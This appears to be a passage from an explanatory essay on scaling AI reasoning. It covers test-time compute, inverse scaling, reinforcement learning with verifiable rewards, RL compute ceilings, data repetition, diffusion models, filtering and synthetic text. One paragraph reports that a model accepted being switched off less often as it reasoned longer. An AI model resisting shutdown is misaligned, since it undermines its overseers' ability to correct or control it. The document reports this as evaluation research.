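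To test the laws, they fitted both versions to 85 existing models and predicted the results of new, heavily overtrained ones. The typical errors were 2.8% for the first version and 8.4% for the second. They then compared models with the same training and test-time budgets. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the best Chinchilla-style model had 455 million parameters and scored 27.3%. By the formulas above, it trained on about 9 billion tokens and had two attempts. An overtrained model with only 37 million parameters trained on about 115 billion tokens, had 27 attempts and scored 49.9%. Overtrained models did better on all eight tasks, and still did better after fine-tuning on the three tasks that had suitable training data.

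All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and on some tasks the winning models scored under 2%. The laws also assume that something can recognise a right answer, and they cover separate attempts rather than long chains of thought. It is unknown whether they hold for frontier reasoning models. If they do, planning for more thinking saves compute but uses more text, which is also scarce. On LAMBADA, the winning model used 12 times as much text as its rival.

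### When more thinking hurts

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to provoke this effect. In one, the model has to count its fruits when it has an apple and an orange, but the question also contains irrelevant statements about probability or irrelevant computer code. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on the version with probabilities and to about 80% on the version with code.

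DeepSeek's R1 showed a larger drop with five distracting statements, from 70% accuracy for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. But the researchers did not set the length of these answers, and a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong. When they asked for particular amounts of reasoning, R1 showed no such drop. The result for Opus 4 is stronger evidence because its accuracy fell in both set-ups.

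Models can also mistake an easy question for a famous hard one. One question mentions a 50.7% chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asks how many rooms there are. Some models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it. In another task, models predicted students' grades from data about their habits. As its reasoning grew longer, Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing it a few examples of students with their actual grades largely fixed the problem.

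Reasoning length affected some answers about safety too. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's responses that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as it reasoned longer. For OpenAI's o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend.

These failures depend on the task and the model. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, and o3 improved with longer reasoning on the counting questions that contained code. All these models are now more than a year old, but the newer ones that McFadyen and colleagues tested could still replace a correct response with a worse one, and often did so on HealthBench.

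### Facts and theorems

How much extra thinking helps depends on whether the model already has the information it needs. The axioms and the statement of a theorem determine which proofs are valid, so a model that knows them needs only computation to find one. But a stranger's birthday can't be worked out from the question, so a model that has never seen the date has about a 1-in-365 chance of guessing it, however long it thinks. Training on a single page that gives the date might be enough for the model to answer correctly.

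Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, argue formally that thinking can't add information about an arbitrary fact, because it works only with what is already in the question and the model's parameters. They also tested 14 reasoning models, without access to outside sources, on three sets of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed.

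Extra thinking often led models to guess. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-oss-20b gave many more wrong answers when it reasoned for longer, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case, its reasoning first placed an event "maybe in 2005" and later expressed fair confidence in the year, without any real evidence. A model can't check a date by reasoning alone, whereas a proof checker would stop a similar mistake in mathematics.

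*Thinking to Recall* and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, both from 2026, found that reasoning can help models recall facts they have stored but can't produce directly. *Thinking to Recall* attributes this partly to the extra computation and partly to related facts that the model writes down along the way, which make the right one easier to retrieve. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, thinking recovered 40–65% of such facts, but only 5–15% of facts the models hadn't stored. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20 points and of popular ones by 11.

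These findings are compatible with those of Zhao, Hooi and Ng, who mostly compared shorter with longer reasoning and noted that some thinking can still beat none. A little thinking may be enough to retrieve a stored fact, after which more adds nothing. A hard proof may need thousands of steps that depend on one another, so the gains can continue for much longer. But the model still needs enough training to find promising steps, which is why extra thinking did so little for Snell's small model on the hardest problems. When a model with a search engine hasn't learned a fact, it can do better by using its test-time compute to look the fact up.

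## Does reinforcement learning add ability or only bring it out?

Extra thinking helps only if a model has some chance of finding the right approach. In reasoning models, much of that chance comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model practises on problems that a program can mark. Researchers disagree about whether this practice teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it reliable at problems it already solved occasionally. Only learning to solve new problems would count as an extension under the second of the three tests.

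### One round of training

The best-known version of RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. In each round, the model writes several separate attempts at the same problem. A checker compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the program against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The system then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the group's average, a number called the advantage:

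A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Finally, it adjusts the parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The next round uses new attempts from the adjusted model.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a right answer also reinforces any wasted or mistaken steps that led to it. GRPO limits how far one update can change each token's probability.

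A right answer counts for more when it is rare. If only one attempt in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65, but if seven are right, each gets 0.38. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves.

If all eight attempts fail, the mean reward and every advantage are 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this happens on exactly the problems for which the model most needs a new approach. This lack of a learning signal is the main theoretical reason to doubt that RLVR can take a model far beyond what it could already do.

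### Base models catch up

The best-known evidence for this doubt is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025), which compared the pass@k of trained models with that of the base models they started from. The mathematics tests used six benchmarks, with several Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Similar tests covered programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

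In one experiment, the researchers followed Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

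Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

The two models also solved largely the same problems. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME exam, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes good lines of reasoning more frequent but does not create them. They also concluded that it narrows the range of problems a model can solve, because it concentrates the model on lines that earned rewards. Making the trained model's choices more random recovered only part of the lost range. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

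*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same pattern on easier questions. It examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Before RL, the model could solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But the paper also reported that a training run that seemed to have stopped improving rose from 30% to 41% accuracy after 2,000 more steps, and it concluded that sustained training can add modest real gains.

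### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. A base model does better than random guessing, but it can still reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and pass@k counts that as a success.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. A separate 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning several times per attempt. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 exam, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was much less clear on two easier benchmarks,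 because the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

They also explain why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. Suppose half the attempts reason soundly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half reason badly and reach it 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.55, so sound attempts beat it by 0.35 on average and faulty ones fall short by the same amount. Training then favours sound reasoning even though the checker grades only the answer. But in the researchers' own training run, even after the model came to answer most of the easier practice questions correctly, a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that rewarding answers alone does not ensure that the written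 reasoning supports the answer or influences it.

Guessing explains part of the base models' success on AIME, but not their results in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues also read solutions by hand and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time.

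### Problems the base model never solves

Another reply is that these training runs were too short. In May 2025 Nvidia researchers published ProRL, for which they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), this training uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. The gains were clearest on puzzles the base model did badly on, but the Nvidia researchers acknowledged some loss of pass@k.

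Even prolonged training reaches a plateau. BroRL, a later method from NVIDIA, tries to get past it by sampling more attempts per problem, which leaves fewer groups in which every attempt fails. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts includes a success 1.6% of the time, and a group of 512 does so 40% of the time.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case of a new ability in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted an old computer game, Manufactoria, in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured patterns they carry. They wrote new puzzles and invented a programming language for the solutions, so no model could have learned either in pretraining. Qwen3-4B solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

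Training with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve the model, because no attempt passed. The researchers then rewarded the share of tests that each program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, but by then a very small share of the model's programs were complete solutions, so the researchers went back to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100% on puzzles held back from training.

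Failing 128 times doesn't prove that the model had no chance of success, but the chance was too low to be useful, and the model had no teacher to copy. The new ability was narrow, though. In the same study's bouncing-ball simulations, trained models did fairly well on harder versions of a task and on new combinations of familiar tasks, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025), a similar study in mathematics, found that accuracy on such problems stayed near zero in most settings after RL.

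Cai and colleagues used a teacher instead of partial credit. They gave each of five models 256 attempts per problem to find the problems at the edge of its ability. A stronger model wrote worked solutions to about 20 of these, and the weaker model trained on them before ordinary GRPO. After three such rounds, pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks was on average 9.8 points higher than the base models'. GRPO without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. This supports the claim that ordinary RLVR adds little coverage, but suggests that a small amount of outside help can overcome that limit. Some of the gain may be plain distillation.

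### New skills from old ones

Making old skills more reliable can also produce what looks like a new one. If a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it completes the whole solution about 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates abilities this way, by improving sub-tasks the model can already solve until it can chain them together.

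Several experiments support the idea that RL can add ability. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues) reports that models gain new skills during RL by combining existing ones. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers than they had practised on and found expressions with structures they had not seen in training. The models learned to split the work evenly between two sub-problems before they learned long, lopsided chains, some of which stayed unreliable.

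In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, the researchers also controlled the pretraining. They taught a small transformer simple rules for rewriting symbols, then applied RL with a reward only for the final answer. After RL, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

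In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on problems with three to five parts worked well when the model had first seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. The researchers say this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. In *OMEGA*, models that mastered two skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both.

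Studies probably disagree partly because they train models on different kinds of tasks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on tasks that combine skills also improved the individual skills, but that training on individual skills might not be enough for the combined tasks. A model seems to need practice at combining skills, and RL can reinforce this only if the model already succeeds occasionally.

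### A few decisive tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. To test which of the trained model's token choices mattered, they had the base model write solutions but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain.

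The trained model consistently began its answers with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with this word was enough to recover 35% of the gain. But forcing it to write "Wait" at set points, to imitate how the trained model checked its work, cut its accuracy to 4.5%. The base model lacked the ability to identify when a check was needed. Most of the tokens borrowed from the trained model were ordinary words with no obvious connection to checking.

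With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the base model had caught up, as Yue and colleagues had also found. The combination solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, while its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. So RL's useful choices don't have to come with a loss of variety, even though they did in the trained model. Zhang and colleagues note that the result doesn't prove that RL creates reasoning the base model could never produce. The combination also runs both models at every step, so it takes more compute for the same number of attempts.

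### A curve with a ceiling

Developers have increased RL compute very quickly from a low starting point. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, 3.75% of the compute used for its pretraining, and OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. To find out what such increases buy, Khatri and colleagues carried out more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

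R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the average success rate on 1,000 problems held back from training, and C is the RL compute. R_0 is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the largest run, B was 1.7, which means a model has made 76% of its gain at twice C_mid, 91% at four times and 98% at ten times, so another tenfold increase would add almost nothing.

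That run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the second half followed it closely. A power law, the usual form for pretraining curves, wrongly predicted from the same data that the model would eventually reach 100%. Three runs of a smaller experiment gave ceilings within about 1.5 points of each other.

The ceiling depends on the training method. The software that writes the attempts and the software that adjusts the parameters calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which corrupts the updates. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer to reduce this mismatch raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The formula that turns advantages into updates also affected the ceiling, as did dropping problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time. Larger batches and longer chains of thought slowed early progress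 but raised the ceiling. A larger MoE model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using one-sixth of its RL compute.

Other choices mainly changed B, which describes how fast performance rises. These included how the system averages over tokens and whether it generates new attempts while the previous update is still running. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation made little difference. When the researchers combined the best options and then reversed them one at a time, most reversals made training less efficient but barely changed the ceiling.

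More RL on a fixed model with a fixed set of problems therefore fails the first of the three tests, because the gains flatten out. The formula doesn't cover enlarging the model and the set of problems as well, which Khatri and colleagues leave for future work. Their ceiling applies to the average success rate, so it can't settle the dispute over pass@k.

### One bit per attempt

Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that RL makes poor use of compute because it gives a model little to learn from. A pass-or-fail reward carries one bit of information when the two outcomes are equally likely and less otherwise. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, each result carries 0.08 bits on average. The model may have to generate 10,000 tokens to get each result, whereas pretraining provides the correct next token at every position. Ord estimated that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information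 per FLOP as pretraining.

The argument helps explain why it is useful to drop problems that a model nearly always solves. At a 90% success rate, the reward for an attempt carries less than half a bit. But information isn't equally useful in pretraining and reinforcement learning. In the Chinchilla example, unpredictable text accounted for 1.69 of the loss of 1.94, so much of what pretraining supplies is noise. A reward measures what a developer wants to improve, and the 4% of tokens in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a small change in behaviour can matter a lot. Rewards can also carry more than one bit, as they did when Sun and colleagues counted the tests each program passed.

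Ord also compared the slopes of two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in thinking raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, but a hundredfold increase in RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, ten times more RL raises the score about as much as three times more thinking. Ord combined this with the earlier estimates of how thinking compares with pretraining and concluded that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take about a million times more RL.

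RL was still good value at first because it cost so little. When RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost by about 9%. When the two cost the same, it multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point and that cheap gains from RL would soon end.

These figures come mostly from one company, OpenAI, and one exam. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, so Ord had to infer the scale. Returns also vary widely with the method. On Ord's figures, going from 20% to 80% on the exam takes 10,000 times more RL. In the largest run by Khatri and colleagues, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain took about five times more. The two measures are not equivalent, because the second has a ceiling of 64.5%, but the gap is a reason not to treat the factor of 10,000 as a general law.

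### Better training or longer answers?

Ord divided the improvement from a base model to a reasoning model into two parts. RL improves answers at a given length, and it lets a model make good use of much longer chains of thought. In Ord's example, the chains became about 30 times longer, and the extra length accounted for most of the gain. If that is typical, much of the apparent benefit of better training comes from extra computation that developers pay for on every question.

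The two parts of this division depend on each other. Ord acknowledges that RL makes the longer chains useful. A base model given the same number of tokens would gain less, so some of the improvement attributed to length is due to training.

Data from Zhang and colleagues allow a rough check. Their RL-trained model used about 6,500 tokens per answer, twice as many as the base model, and got about 20% of the problems right in one attempt. The base model needed four attempts, or about 13,000 tokens, to reach a similar figure, and only if something could pick out the right answer. For this small model, RL therefore at least halved the computation needed for the same result.

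## Can compute make up for missing data?

Longer thinking and reinforcement learning both start from a base model, which learns from text. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025), the supply of web text grows by about 3% each year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. A developer with compute to spare can train on the same text several times, change the training so that the model learns more from each pass, filter the text less strictly, or have another model write new text. In most controlled tests with scarce text, these methods help about as much as 1.3 to 5 times more text would, which would postpone the data limit by less than two years.

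### Training on the same text again

Researchers call one full pass over a training set an epoch. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, the 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, gives a formula for how much fresh text repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra epochs after the first, and R* is a constant the researchers estimated at about 15. Each extra epoch adds slightly less than the one before. One trillion tokens seen four times (R = 3) count as about 3.7 trillion, almost as good as four trillion fresh ones. Seen 40 times, they count as only about 15 trillion, and no number of epochs can take the total past 16 trillion. In the Chinchilla example, even an infinitely large model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.85. By this formula, repeating those tokens endlessly would lower that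 loss to about 1.77.

The formula is based on more than 400 training runs. The largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, had a loss only 0.5% higher when trained on 44 billion tokens four times than when trained on 178 billion tokens once. Mixing in Python code also increased the usable data by up to a factor of two, even for tests of ordinary language.

The formula doesn't account for the harm that extra epochs can do. A model that sees the same text too often overfits, meaning it memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything new. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly by working out how much fresh text would have given the same model the same loss. Suppose a model sees a billion tokens four times and reaches the same loss as if it had seen 3.4 billion tokens once. The three billion repeated tokens were equivalent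 to 2.4 billion fresh ones, so each was worth 0.8 of a fresh token.

In these experiments a second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of fresh text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after about

2.7 (D/N)^0.24 epochs

where D counts every token the model sees, repeats included, and N is the number of parameters. That is five or six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. The 2023 formula puts the same point at about 25 epochs. Where a comparison was possible, about a quarter of the runs with repeated text ended up worse than a single pass over the same text, which the older formula can't represent.

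The harm from repeating text depends on the number of extra epochs divided by unique tokens per parameter, so larger models tolerate less repetition of the same text. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grew along with the model, the best number of epochs hardly changed.

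Chai and Xiong also calculated the best use of a growing compute budget when the amount of text is fixed. For half a billion unique tokens, predicted loss was lowest with 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, more compute raised the predicted loss, whether it went into a larger model or more epochs. Repetition with an ordinary training recipe therefore fails the first of the three tests. Most of these models were tiny, but developers of larger ones also stop repeating data early. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a 20-billion-parameter MoE model that was trained for four epochs on 570 billion high-quality tokens and then on other data.

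### Unlimited compute, limited text

Chai and Xiong kept the same training recipe throughout. Kim and colleagues instead asked how much a better recipe could help if compute were unlimited. They used only 200 million tokens of web text and first confirmed that ordinary training overfits when the model is too large or trains for too many epochs.

Their first remedy was much stronger weight decay, which makes memorising harder by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. Developers usually set it to 0.1, but the best value for the largest models was 3.2. With properly tuned settings, the loss fell steadily as models grew.

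Their second remedy was to train an ensemble of several models on the same text, each from a different random starting point, and average their predictions. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns, so three models of 300 million parameters together beat the estimated loss of a single, infinitely large one. The table gives the limits the researchers estimated by extending their curves.

| Method, with 200 million unique tokens | Estimated lowest loss | Text saved compared with standard training |
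|---|---|---|
| Standard training, best size and number of epochs | 3.75 | – |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.3-fold |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | – |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.2-fold |

The best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the effect of training on 3.75 times as much text. By the 6ND rule, training it took about 10^20 FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as a compute-optimal single pass over the same 200 million tokens. A developer whose largest run already strains its compute budget couldn't scale up that much, though stronger weight decay alone takes far less compute.

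An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process every token. Distillation avoids this. The researchers had eight 300-million-parameter models write text together, then trained one new model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth as much compute to run.

In a test on mathematical text, eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed. The comparison overstates their method's advantage, because the model trained on more text used settings from an earlier paper, and smaller batches alone had raised the score with 4 billion training tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

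The saving seems to stay about the same as the amount of text grows. Between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, the loss curves for the different recipes had almost the same exponent. If that holds at larger scales, better recipes have the same effect as multiplying the amount of text by a constant, and there is still a minimum loss that only more text can lower.

### Diffusion models

A masked diffusion model learns by filling in blanks, whereas an ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it. For each training text, the system hides a random share of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. During training, the blanks fall in different places each time the model sees a text, so it rarely trains on exactly the same prediction problem twice.

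For *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on up to 100 million unique tokens. With a compute-optimal single pass, the diffusion model was far worse, with a loss of 10.65 against 7.07. With repeated data, the best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50 epochs, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 and showed no sign of overfitting. Fitting the 2023 formula to these results gave an R* of about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for autoregressive ones.

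Diffusion models need a great deal of compute before they outperform autoregressive models, and the break-even point rises slightly faster than the square of the amount of text. The published formula gives about 5 × 10^19 FLOP for 100 million tokens and about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a trillion, though a trillion tokens is far outside the range tested.

Much of the diffusion models' lead came from training the ordinary models with too little weight decay. Both kinds of model had used the customary 0.1, which Kim and colleagues had found too low for ordinary models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens. At the customary setting, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42.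 The diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's true loss, so the two were roughly level.

Gao, Luo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) by training models of 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. The ordinary model averaged 46.8% on six benchmarks and the diffusion model 48.1%. Hiding random input tokens from the ordinary model raised its average to 48.0%, so masking accounted for nearly all of the difference. Dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the feed-forward network's internal values at each training step, raised the ordinary model's average to 51.3%.

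Masking still helps when weight decay is already strong. Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary model on each text twice at every step, once intact and once with random tokens hidden, and estimated that this was worth about 1.3 times more text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested other ways of varying the text. Without augmentation, the model's loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and then rose steadily. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.841. Combining a lower replacement rate with training on some texts backwards and sometimes predicting a token further ahead lowered it to 3.805. But these runs used a weight decay of only 0.033, while Kim and colleagues had found 0.8 best for a model of the same size, so a better-tuned baseline might have closed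 part of the gap.

### Better text or more text?

Developers have also improved the text they train on, and at small scale this has saved more compute than improving the models. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better models. The two gains were mostly independent.

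A compute-optimal run of that size needs only about 6 billion tokens, and the 2019 collection, OpenWebText, already had about 9 billion. The 12-fold gain therefore probably reflects the quality of the text much more than its quantity. Later collections drew on the whole web and used trained classifiers to pick out the most useful pages.

Patel and Han doubt that data would matter as much in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text crowds out good text, but a large one may be able to learn from almost any text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which is a problem for frontier models that train on up to 100 times as many tokens as is compute-optimal. Patel and Han also think their measure undervalues work on models, since much of that work went into making very large training runs possible. Small tests can miss such benefits, as the earlier comparison of Transformers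 and LSTMs showed.

An experiment supports the doubt about filtering. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes on each version until more training stopped helping. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but it gave better results than all five filtered versions when models had at least 330 million parameters and enough training.

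Larger models could even learn from text that looks worthless. Mohri and colleagues added documents whose words were in random order, up to eight times the volume of the original sample, and a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most of these mixtures than without them. Shuffled text can still show a model which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris" in "The capital of France is Paris." The researchers expect real harm from plausible but false text, such as many pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France, but in a brief check they found little of this in Common Crawl.

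The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grows quickly with the size of the collection. A one-billion-parameter model needed about one epoch on 670 million tokens, three on 2 billion and ten on 10 billion. Extending this trend to a collection of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers estimate that unfiltered text would outperform text selected by a standard filter at about 10^30 FLOP, ten times the largest run that Epoch AI projects for 2030. The estimate extrapolates from results on 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times as large. The researchers tested only dense models, without synthetic data.

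For now, the best filter depends on how much compute a developer has for each token of text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that training on more loosely filtered text beat repeating only the best text, although the better text won when both sets were the same size. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), training on only the top quality tier began to hurt performance beyond about 10^21 FLOP, and keeping the weaker text but labelling its quality worked better.

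### Text written by models

Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, though they call its value a crucial question. If synthetic data can't effectively enlarge a text collection, they expect the main source of progress in pretraining to stall.

Developers make synthetic text in several ways. A model can rephrase an existing web page, for example as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers, while keeping the facts of the original. It can also write something new, such as a textbook chapter on a given topic, but the facts then come from what the model learned in training. In mathematics and programming, developers can also generate many solutions and keep only those that pass a check.

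Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared the first two kinds by training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, but a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone at the larger data budgets. Textbooks alone did notably worse than web text, and in mixtures they helped less than rephrased text. The web text was unfiltered, so good filtering might have produced some of the same speed-up.

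Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues used a stronger baseline in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on about 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on DCLM, the best collection of filtered web text, gave an average of 13.77.

| Web pages rewritten as | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half web text |
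|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Most of the gain came from factual questions and reading comprehension, and the rewritten text did worse than web text on some tests of common sense. The researchers warn that part of the gain may come from the rewritten text resembling the benchmarks. But replacing half of the high-quality web text with rewritten low-quality pages raised the score from 11.82 to 12.99, which is some of the best evidence that rephrasing can increase the amount of usable text.

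The model that does the rewriting doesn't have to be large. Niklaus and colleagues saw little benefit beyond a billion parameters, while Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model beat a 3-billion-parameter one but that 70 billion parameters brought no further gain. Varied output mattered more. Qwen 3 followed the instructions perfectly but began 7,619 of 10,000 texts with the same word. SmolLM2 completed only 68% of its solutions in a smaller sample, yet models learned more from its varied output.

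These experiments had plenty of web text available, so they mainly measure how much a model learns from each token. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) tested real scarcity. It started with 200 million tokens of web text and used a larger model to generate 32 synthetic versions of each document. Simple rephrasing helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text. Joining the versions into long documents raised this figure to 1.64, and adding generated "latent thoughts" raised it to 1.80. The larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, had itself been trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the gain may come from knowledge outside the limited text. A developer that has already used nearly all available text has no such outside source.

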